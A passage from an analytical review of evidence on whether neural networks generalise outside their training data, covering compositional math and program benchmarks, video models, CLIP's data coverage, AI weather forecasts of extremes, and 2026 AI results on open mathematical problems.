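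After further training on the string problems, the pretrained models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B scored 8.52% and 0.01% on new combinations. After training on two-step problems, both scored 0% on one-step problems. These results are better evidence because both models had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text. Even so, they had to learn the notation from the narrow dataset, in 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in all. That much training on one format may override what a model learned before. A more direct test would be to describe the operations in plain English and ask a model, with no further training, to shift a string twice.

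The models failed on the new combination at first, but learned it quickly when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. Zhao and colleagues call such training a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. An equally good interpretation is that the models already had the operations and needed only a few examples to learn to combine them in this way.

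### Mathematical skills, separately and together

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of generalisation in real mathematics. Exploratory generalisation applies a known method to harder problems, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. Compositional generalisation combines two methods. Transformative generalisation requires a new method because the familiar one fails or becomes impractically long. Forty templates generate the problems, and a program computes the answers.

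They first tested four language models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, without further training. Accuracy fell from near 100% on the simplest problems to near zero on the hardest. A fall in accuracy is not by itself evidence that a model lacks the rule, because a model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself will solve 37% of 100-step problems and 5% of 300-step problems.

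However, calculation errors do not seem to be the whole explanation here. When DeepSeek-R1 got the rank of a matrix wrong, the share of its text spent on calculation fell from about 65% at the lowest difficulty to below 40% at the highest, while the share spent on guesses rose. The calculations it did carry out became more accurate. In about 38% of its wrong answers to the simplest problems across the benchmark, it had reached the correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. These failures look like poor execution of a method the model has learned.

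More attempts helped only up to a certain level of difficulty. In one task about distributing letters among containers, 32 attempts brought success close to 100% on easy problems, but accuracy at the highest level stayed at zero. A standard algorithm needs to track only 36 states to solve one such problem, so it would easily fit in the space the models had. The results are direct evidence about these four models, without extrapolating from smaller networks, but not about models released since. The experiment also does not show whether the point of collapse is fixed or moves with better training.

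The training experiments used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 problems per setting. Training on the two easiest levels often improved accuracy at the next level. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 percentage points on the trained levels and 53 points on the harder one. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On greatest common divisor problems, even training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%.

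Gains from combining skills were smaller. One setting trained the model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1=(x^2+1)(x^3-1)\quad\text{and}\quad x^4-3x^2-4=(x^2+1)(x^2-4).$$

The answer is *x*² + 1. Training on the separate skills produced no improvement on such problems. In most other settings, accuracy on the combined problems rose by about 6 points or less, while accuracy on the individual skills often exceeded 69%. The best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing one skill with another reduced the gain.

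Sun and colleagues say that the models mastered the separate skills, but training on one of them, matching patterns of letters, raised accuracy only from 6% to 22%. A model that usually fails at one part of a problem will usually fail at the whole, even if it can combine parts well. The polynomial problem also requires more than combining two skills, because the solver has to recognise that a polynomial can have divisors in the same sense as a whole number.

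On problems that called for a new method, accuracy usually stayed near zero. In one case, practising the conventional method lowered the model's accuracy on unconventional matrix problems from 70% to 40%. This suggests that narrow practice can make a model use a method on problems it doesn't suit, which may also have happened to the models that Zhao and colleagues trained further. It is less clear whether results from a 7-billion-weight model given 1,000 practice problems apply to models with far more training on far more varied mathematics.

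### Programs with unfamiliar structure

None of these tests measures how far a new problem lies from the training data. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured this distance in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, using short programs. They listed every formula that combines *x* with up to six operations, such as multiplication, sine and square root, and kept about 7 million. A transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs from one formula and had to write a formula that matched them all. They trained it on a million formulas from one part of this collection and tested it on formulas from other parts.

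They described each formula in two ways, using 32 numbers each time. The semantic description summarises the shape of the formula's graph, and the syntactic description summarises how its operations fit together. The distance between formulas can be calculated under either description, which makes it possible to separate two kinds of shift. In a density shift, the training and test formulas cover the same region but sample parts of it at different rates. In a support shift, the test formulas come from outside the training region.

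Density shifts could reduce accuracy considerably. A model trained on a sample chosen for varied graphs found 30.5% of formulas on its first attempt when the test sample was of the same kind, but only about 10% on samples chosen in other ways. A model trained on a sample varied in both graphs and structure was less accurate than the first model at its best but more consistent, scoring between 18.9% and 19.5% on all three tests.

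For support shifts, the training region contained the 80% of formulas nearest the centre. The test formulas were either new ones from that region or ones from outside it.

| Description used to divide the formulas | First attempt, inside | First attempt, outside | Ten attempts, inside | Ten attempts, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the graph | 13.1% | 13.1% | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Structure of the formula | 18.8% | 13.0% | 41.6% | 30.5% |

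Performance did not drop on unfamiliar graphs, but on unfamiliar structures it fell by about 30% of its former value. Even there, 13.0% of first attempts were correct, which is far above guessing among millions of possible formulas, and the model kept most of the ability it had inside the region. It therefore seems able to extrapolate to new structures, though less accurately, whereas Voigt and colleagues conclude that transformers struggle severely to do so.

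Part of that drop in performance may not come from extrapolation. Formulas far from the centre may be longer or have rarer arrangements, which would make them harder even for a model trained on them. Training a second model on other formulas from the outer region, then testing both models on the same outer formulas, would separate the two explanations.

When training and test samples differed, the formulas the model solved were closer to training examples, on average, than those it failed on. Voigt and colleagues call this fuzzy retrieval, in which the model interpolates between known programs. Bonnasse-Gahot found the same link between distance and accuracy in image classifiers. But a model that had learned to combine operations, and was less reliable with unusual arrangements, would also produce this pattern. And if the model mainly retrieved programs with similar behaviour, its accuracy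 should have fallen on unfamiliar graphs.

Accuracy both inside and outside the training region rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power. The difference in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar structures also grew with computing power. The models had two to eight layers and wrote their formulas without intermediate reasoning, which Voigt and colleagues name as a limitation.

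They suggest that large language models do well on programming tests because internet-scale training data contain a similar program for almost every test problem. This is possible, but their experiment cannot confirm it. For commercial models, nobody outside the company can measure how far the test problems are from the training data, and the same scores could come from models that have learned to combine operations better. If the hypothesis is right, accuracy should fall with distance from the nearest training program among problems of equal difficulty, which someone with access to the data could check.

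### Video models and the laws of motion

Physical laws provide another test because they also hold at speeds and for objects that a model has not seen. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained video generators to predict the motion of simple shapes. According to their project page, the videos came from a two-dimensional simulator that could produce as many as needed. The shapes moved according to basic mechanics, such as the law of inertia and the conservation of energy.

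The models generalised perfectly to new videos from the training distribution. Their generalisation to new combinations of familiar elements improved measurably as the researchers scaled up the models and data. Outside the training distribution, the models failed. According to Kang, Yue and colleagues, they imitated the closest training example instead of following a general law. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and then shape. This order suggests that a model trained only on red balls and blue squares would treat a blue ball more like a blue square than like a red ball.

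This is some of the clearest evidence for the direct-fit argument, since Hasson and colleagues also describe networks as placing a new input among similar past ones. It also shows that success on combinations can improve with scale while failure outside the range persists, so evidence about one should not be treated as evidence about the other. But the models were trained only on simulated shapes. With such data, colour may be as good a guide as any to which past case is relevant, and little in the data indicates that motion does not depend on colour. Ordinary video, by contrast, shows objects of every colour falling in the same way.

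*The Power of Next-Frame Prediction for Learning Physical Laws* reaches a more favourable conclusion. This 2024 study trained models to predict the next frame in six sets of simulated videos, then used linear classifiers or regressions to predict physical properties from the models' internal variables. These predictions were much better than those of reasonable baselines. The two studies can both be right, because a model may encode a property such as gravity for videos like those it was trained on and still use it wrongly at an unfamiliar speed.

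Larger video models still have difficulty with combinations. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark for such models, compares events governed by one law with events in which several laws apply in turn, each stage starting from the position and velocity at the end of the previous one. The models generally did worse on events with several laws than on those with one, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. The study attributes the first difference to trouble in carrying physical states from one stage to the next. Some drop would occur anyway, since a model that gets each of two stages right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would get both right only 49% of the time. The result would show that combining laws is itself difficult only if the models scored lower on the combined events than their scores on the separate stages predict.

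## How broader training data changes out-of-distribution performance

Most of the networks described so far were trained on narrow data, so their failures don't show what broader data would do. Hasson and colleagues predict that dense, wide sampling turns extrapolation into interpolation. Nearly everyone expects training on sketches, for example, to improve a network's performance on sketches. Their more distinctive prediction is that broader data should do little for inputs that remain outside the interpolation zone. Testing this requires knowing what the training data cover, and few standard benchmarks provide that information.

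### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on held-out and shifted data. The shifted data included new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet collected in nearly the same way as the originals, images with added fog, satellite pictures from later years, and wildlife photographs from new camera sites. They plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its held-out accuracy.

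With both axes rescaled by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal probability used earlier, the points lay close to a straight line. On most shifts, the line explained between 94% and 99.7% of the variance. Models that did better on held-out data also did better on shifted data, but the line generally ran below the diagonal, meaning that accuracy was lower on the shifted data.

They explain the line with a simple model. Inputs of class *y* = ±1 scatter around the point *y*μ in *d* dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1 answers with the sign of θ·*x*, so it is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). A shift then multiplies μ by α, adds β times a random unit vector Δ to it, and multiplies the noise by γ. It follows that

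$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{old}})+\frac{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}.$$

In high dimensions θ·Δ is about 1/√*d*, so the last term is nearly zero and every classifier lies close to the same line. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 80% accuracy before the shift has about 72% after it, and one with 95% has about 87.5%.

The last term is small only because the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier, but reversing the colours in Colored MNIST changes a cue that many networks use. Classifiers that rely on colour to different degrees will then lose different amounts of accuracy, and their accuracies need not lie on a line.

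Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the linear trend between held-out and out-of-distribution accuracy. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95%. For CIFAR-10 images with random noise added equally in all directions, the linear fit explained only 44% of the variance, compared with 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

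The line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy helps distinguish the effect of more data from that of broader data. Networks trained on random samples of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the training set, all fell on the same line. More examples from the same source raised both accuracies, but did not raise out-of-distribution accuracy above what the line predicts. Nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as deep networks, so falling on it is not evidence that a network has learned anything less local than a nearest-neighbour method does.

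Pretraining on a different dataset sometimes changed the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, but on satellite images both groups followed the same line. Miller and colleagues suggest that the varied camera angles in ImageNet help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. If that is right, broader training data help when they vary in the same way that the test data differ from the original training data.

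### Whether benchmarks hide shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks seldom make shortcuts fail, so accuracy on the line is not good evidence that shortcuts are rare in practice. If better models owed their accuracy to shortcuts, they should do worse only when the shortcuts fail. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on an unstable cue, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line, so they call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts.

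Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with a set of chest images in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well at any hospital whose images also come largely from treated patients, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A benchmark made from several such hospitals could therefore show accuracy on the line even if all the models relied on the tube.

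This criticism concerns what the benchmarks are used for, since a collection of shifts that rarely breaks shortcuts may still be a fair sample of the shifts a satellite classifier will meet. Researchers who keep only benchmarks without accuracy on the line also risk circularity, because they can't then use those benchmarks to show that held-out accuracy seldom carries over to shifted data.

Models with higher held-out accuracy can do better on a shifted test set as a whole but worse on a subset of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the shifted test sets of several benchmarks for such subsets. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between held-out and shifted-test accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In other datasets,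 the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation ranged from about 6% of a set of sketches to nearly half of a set of online comments.

Accuracy can fall on 77% of the images and still rise overall if it rises enough on the rest. For example, if a better model's accuracy falls from 70% to 66% on that 77% and rises from 40% to 90% on the rest, its overall accuracy rises from 63.1% to 71.5%. The correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls on the subset, but not by how much.

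A search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance, so the researchers checked each subset on models that hadn't been used to choose it. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed a weak one, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result either. Some of the subsets also made sense to people. In the wildlife photographs, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones tended to show bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. The selected images look less like the training data, as one would expect from the direct-fit argument.

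A negative correlation can also arise without shortcuts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough. They prove a lower bound on the error under shift for linear classifiers in this situation. A model can use nuisance features to fit noise in its training examples with little loss of accuracy on held-out data, and then make errors when those features change.

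### CLIP and the role of web data

CLIP seemed to avoid these limits, because it classified sketches and paintings much better than networks trained on ImageNet. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Training brings the lists for matching pairs close together and pushes the lists for other pairs apart. To classify a photograph, a user gives CLIP a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the caption whose list is closest to the image's. CLIP therefore needs no training on the classes of a particular benchmark.

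A model's effective robustness is the amount by which its out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy would usually predict. CLIP's effective robustness is high, and it differs from the ImageNet networks in several ways that might explain this. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, ruled out training set size, the use of language and the contrastive loss (the objective that pulls matching pairs together) as explanations for the large gains. Robustness changed substantially when they switched the training data from captioned ImageNet images to YFCC, a set of captioned photographs from Flickr. They conclude that the training distribution accounts for most of CLIP's robustness, and that text is useful mainly because it makes broad training sets easy to assemble.

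This weakens Burgert and colleagues' suggestion that text itself directs CLIP towards an image's meaning, but leaves open which property of the training distribution matters. CLIP might have learned features from a wide variety of photographs and been able to use them for drawings too, in which case broader data would have improved extrapolation. Or it might have trained on so many drawings that it did not need to extrapolate to them.

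### Training CLIP on photographs alone

To separate these explanations, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the drawings from a set of 200 million captioned images from LAION, a public collection gathered from the web. An earlier study had removed images that closely resembled test images and found that CLIP still generalised well. But at least 6.4% of the images left in that study's training set, more than 11 million, were renditions, meaning sketches, paintings, graphics and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. These were in the same style as the supposedly unfamiliar test images.

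Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They set the classifiers to 98% precision, which left about 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions and discarded many ambiguous images. They cleaned the test sets the same way, then trained CLIP from scratch on four training sets of equal size. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

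| Training images (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing fewer than a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. The comparison with random LAION images is less controlled, because those also include ambiguous images. As the training sets grew from 4 to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs stayed at around 40% of the accuracy of models trained on as many random images on most rendition tests, so adding photographs did not close the gap.

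Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation. They have good evidence that most of CLIP's advantage on renditions came from renditions in its training data. But "illusion" overstates the results, because an accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing among so many classes. They also found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Photographs must therefore have taught the models something that applies to renditions, though much less per image than renditions did.

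The experiment removed a whole style, so it doesn't show whether a model can apply what it learns about a style to classes it hasn't seen in that style. A model trained on sketches of animals but only photographs of furniture might recognise a sketched chair, which would be compositional generalisation, or it might need sketches of chairs. Removing the renditions of half the classes from training and then testing on those renditions would show which is true. The same question arose with Jo and Bengio's filtered photographs, where training on every filter closed the gap but nobody tested a new filter.

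### Concept frequency and accuracy

Training data may include a concept but have very few examples of it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of fish, from 27 evaluation datasets occurred in five collections of captioned images. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

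On average, performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\,\log_{10}f,$$

where *f* is the number of training images that show the concept. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *b* is 10 percentage points and that accuracy is 40% for a concept with 1,000 images. Then 10,000 images give 50%, 100,000 give 60% and a million give 70%. The first gain of ten points takes 9,000 more images, and the third takes 900,000 more. Doubling the number of images always adds about three points, however many there were before. This is what Udandarao and colleagues mean when they say that linear improvement needs exponentially more data.

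The better performance on common concepts does not seem to come only from the training set being more likely to contain near copies of their test images. Removing the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets lowered performance but left the logarithmic pattern in place. The pattern also appeared in models trained on purely synthetic images and captions. Common things may also be easier to recognise, as a dog is easier to tell from other animals than one rare warbler is from another. The comparison across real concepts doesn't rule this out, and the formula should not be read as a forecast of what adding images of one concept would do. The plots also average over groups of concepts, which hides how much individual concepts differ.

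The relation can't hold without limit, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. It also doesn't cover concepts that never occur in training, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. It applies to differences in density within the training distribution. These results fit a gradual scale better than a strict division between inputs inside and outside an interpolation "zone", because models do badly on rare concepts even though those concepts appear in the training data. In all the collections, most concepts were rare.

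Later experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues qualify the result. The number of photographs in the training data affected how many sketches a model needed to be accurate on sketches, so counting the examples of one concept or style leaves out what a model learns from related images.

### Withholding strong cyclones

Correct extrapolation is easier to define in weather forecasting, because the same physical laws apply in a hurricane as on an ordinary day. A traditional forecast starts from current observations and solves approximate equations for the motion of the atmosphere. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on records of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state. These records usually come from a reanalysis such as ERA5, which combines old observations with a physics-based model to estimate past conditions everywhere on Earth.

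Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, trained several versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet, including one on all the data and another on data without strong tropical cyclones. When they tested the second version on the strongest cyclones, it could not forecast them accurately. Its forecasts of ordinary global weather were about as good as those of the full version, so an average score over all weather would not have revealed the difference.

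They then withheld strong cyclones from only one ocean basin. The models trained this way still showed some skill at forecasting the strongest cyclones in that basin, so they had applied what they learned about strong storms in one ocean to another. The models could instead have learned that storms in that basin always stay weak, since the training data contained no counterexample and the inputs indirectly reveal the location. Sun and others call this kind of transfer "translocation" in a follow-up on Dubai's record rainfall in 2024.

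The version trained without any strong cyclones had to predict outside the range of its examples, while the one-basin versions had to combine a familiar strength with a familiar place. The network did better with the new combination, as did Kang, Yue and colleagues' video models. Its failure outside the range supports the direct-fit argument. Its success across basins is harder to reconcile with that argument, unless "near" means physically similar regardless of location. That definition would imply that the network has learned a fairly general description of a storm.

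A model can also do poorly on cases that are rare, but not absent, in its training data. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted tropical cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models. But it did worse than them on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

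### Record-breaking heat

Weather that breaks a local record also tests extrapolation. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, released in 2025 and published in 2026) compared forecasts of such events. The AI models had larger errors than the leading physics-based forecast on record heat, cold and wind, and tended to forecast too few records, which looked like another failure to extrapolate.

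Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found the opposite for heat. They compared AI models that forecast a range of possible outcomes with the ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF, which runs a physics-based model many times from slightly different conditions. Over land worldwide, the AI models did better on heat extremes, including records, in every region and at every lead time examined. The AI models also missed fewer records, and station measurements confirmed the results.

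Wessel and colleagues attribute many of the earlier failures to comparing single forecasts of different quantities. Suppose a place has a record of 42 °C, and the current weather gives a 70% chance of 38 °C in five days and a 30% chance of 44 °C. A network trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 39.8 °C, so it will never forecast a record here, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A single run of a good physics-based model gives 44 °C about 30% of the time. The network appears unable to produce extremes because it was trained to forecast the average.

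Averaging doesn't explain everything that Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found. On days when the temperature reaches 44 °C, the averaged forecast has a squared error of 4.2², or about 17.6. A single run that is right 30% of the time and otherwise off by 6 degrees has an average squared error of 0.7 × 36 = 25.2. Averaging alone should therefore have given the network smaller squared errors, even on record days. The physics-based model may have had better information about those days. Choosing only the record days also favours forecasts that run too hot. A forecaster who always predicted 44 °C would have no error on record days, but an average squared error of 25.2 over all days, against 7.6 for the averaged forecast.

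Scoring the full range of outcomes avoids both problems. A common measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx,$$

where *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *x*, and *y* is the actual temperature. Lower is better. In the example, stating the correct odds gives a score of 0.54 when the temperature is 38 °C and 2.94 when it is 44 °C, for an average of 1.26. The single forecast of 39.8 °C averages 2.52, so a model that knows the odds gets credit for them.

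*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. Two of them had further training on the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. Measured by CRPS, these two improved on the ECMWF ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. But the distribution of storm strengths in their forecasts stayed close to that in ERA5, so it still depended on the data that made up most of their training.

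These results overturn the claim that AI models in general do worse than physics-based ones on record heat. They are weaker evidence about extrapolation beyond everything in the training data, because records are local. A temperature of 44 °C may be unprecedented in one city but ordinary in a desert that is also in the training data. The network may be transferring what it learned from one region to another, as FourCastNet did across ocean basins. Wessel and colleagues also tested different AI models from those in the earlier comparison, so part of the improvement may come from better models as well as from a better test.

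The result on withheld cyclones holds despite the finding about averaging. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of one model that differed only in their training data. They had the same training objective, so averaging affected each of them. Repeating the experiment with a probabilistic model would show whether such a model assigns a realistic probability to storms stronger than any in its training data.

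### Undisclosed training data

The most informative of these studies establish coverage separately from performance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues and Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues chose their models' training data. Udandarao and colleagues counted what the training data contained, and weather records show how hot each place had been before. The researchers could therefore tell which inputs were covered before they looked at the accuracy, which keeps the claim that networks succeed only inside the interpolation zone from becoming true by definition.

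Outside researchers can learn little about extrapolation by testing a model whose training data are secret. If the model recognises an unusual kind of drawing, it may have extrapolated from photographs or trained on many similar drawings. If it fails, the concept may be absent from its data, or present but poorly learned. Even the term "in-distribution" is unclear for pretrained models, as Miller and colleagues note, because the training set includes the pretraining data as well as the examples for the task.

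Public datasets can stand in for closed ones to some extent. Udandarao and colleagues found that the same concepts tended to be common or rare in all the datasets they examined, despite differences in how these were gathered and filtered. They used this agreement to build *Let It Wag!*, a test set of rare concepts. Models trained on closed datasets, including OpenAI's original data for CLIP and Google's WebLI, also did much worse on it, which suggests that the same concepts are rare in those datasets too.

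An ordinary web crawl can substitute for a model's undisclosed training data only if the two are similar. A company that buys specialist images, generates synthetic ones or adds rare concepts could have quite different coverage. Testing a model on images made after its training ended rules out exact copies, but the new images can still resemble training images, as a new sketch of a cat resembles millions of older ones.

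Even with open data, people can be misled if they look for the wrong kind of overlap between training and test images. The earlier LAION study removed near copies of test images but left millions of pictures in the same style. Finding those pictures required a purpose-built classifier and access to every image. A company could run the same kind of check on its own data and publish the counts without releasing the images. Outsiders would still have to trust the classifier and the counts, but they could tell whether the training data covered a test well or the test required extrapolation.

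## What solutions to open problems show about extrapolation

Training data cannot contain a proof that nobody has found, even if the data is secret. Correct solutions to open mathematical problems are therefore the strongest apparent evidence that networks can extrapolate, although the training data may still have contained every idea used in a solution.

### Two benchmarks with unseen answers

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, collected 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems on a website he maintains. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Under the rules on the benchmark's page (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026), each system gets one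 attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested before its release, solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other systems solved none.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release, described below, and did not follow the benchmark's rules, so 17 is not a score for any model. None of the tested models with a published training cutoff could have seen these solutions in training, since the latest cutoff was June 2026.

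Earlier claims about Erdős problems were less reliable. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten of them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* describes an earlier OpenAI claim in which the model had only found a published solution. It also reports the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that many Erdős problems stayed open for decades because hardly anyone had tried them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a database of attempts put AI's success rate at 1% to 2%, mostly on easier problems. Bloom's selection addresses Tao's concern by leaving out easy and neglected questions.

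ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best score of any leading model was 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In September, it measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness, the software that passes observations and actions between the model and the game. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's methods for managing what stays in the model's input. The scored games are not public, but developers can train on similar games, so a high score is weaker evidence of novelty than a new proof is.

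### What has been verified

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model was given roughly 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results have a complete proof in Lean. The counts below come from those percentages.

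| | Number | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed full solutions | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Main results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than a day after releasing them. By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42%. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that lack a Lean proof.

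Lean confirms that a complete proof establishes the statement written in the code, but a person still has to check that this statement is the original problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet done so for the formalised results. A team led by Anders Hansen had already found a related mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the Lean code and the accompanying paper contain different arguments, though Hansen thinks the code probably does reflect a solution.

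The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has been checked more thoroughly. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified both the proof and the formal statement of the hypothesis. That formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

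Anthropic researchers then cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the shorter version and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December the institute offering a prize for the problem had not decided whether to award it, and that the mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof. Neither point is a reason to think the proof was in Claude's training data.

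However, Claude did not find this proof alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. By his own account, Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many were needed. OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what a model can do unaided, though most of them are less certain. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt.

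### How generating and checking can reach a new result

The companies have not published all their methods, but the general mechanism is well known. A model proposes many candidate solutions, a checker rejects the wrong ones, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce candidates like those that passed.

Checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. A program can check any proposed answer to the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection. One of these problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668 by 668 grid of +1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry gives products that sum to zero. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but no computer could try all 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid.

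A chain of familiar steps can lead somewhere unfamiliar. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and at each step the model has a 30% chance of choosing the right move from among techniques it knows well. A complete attempt then succeeds with probability

$$0.3^{20}\approx3.5\times10^{-11},$$

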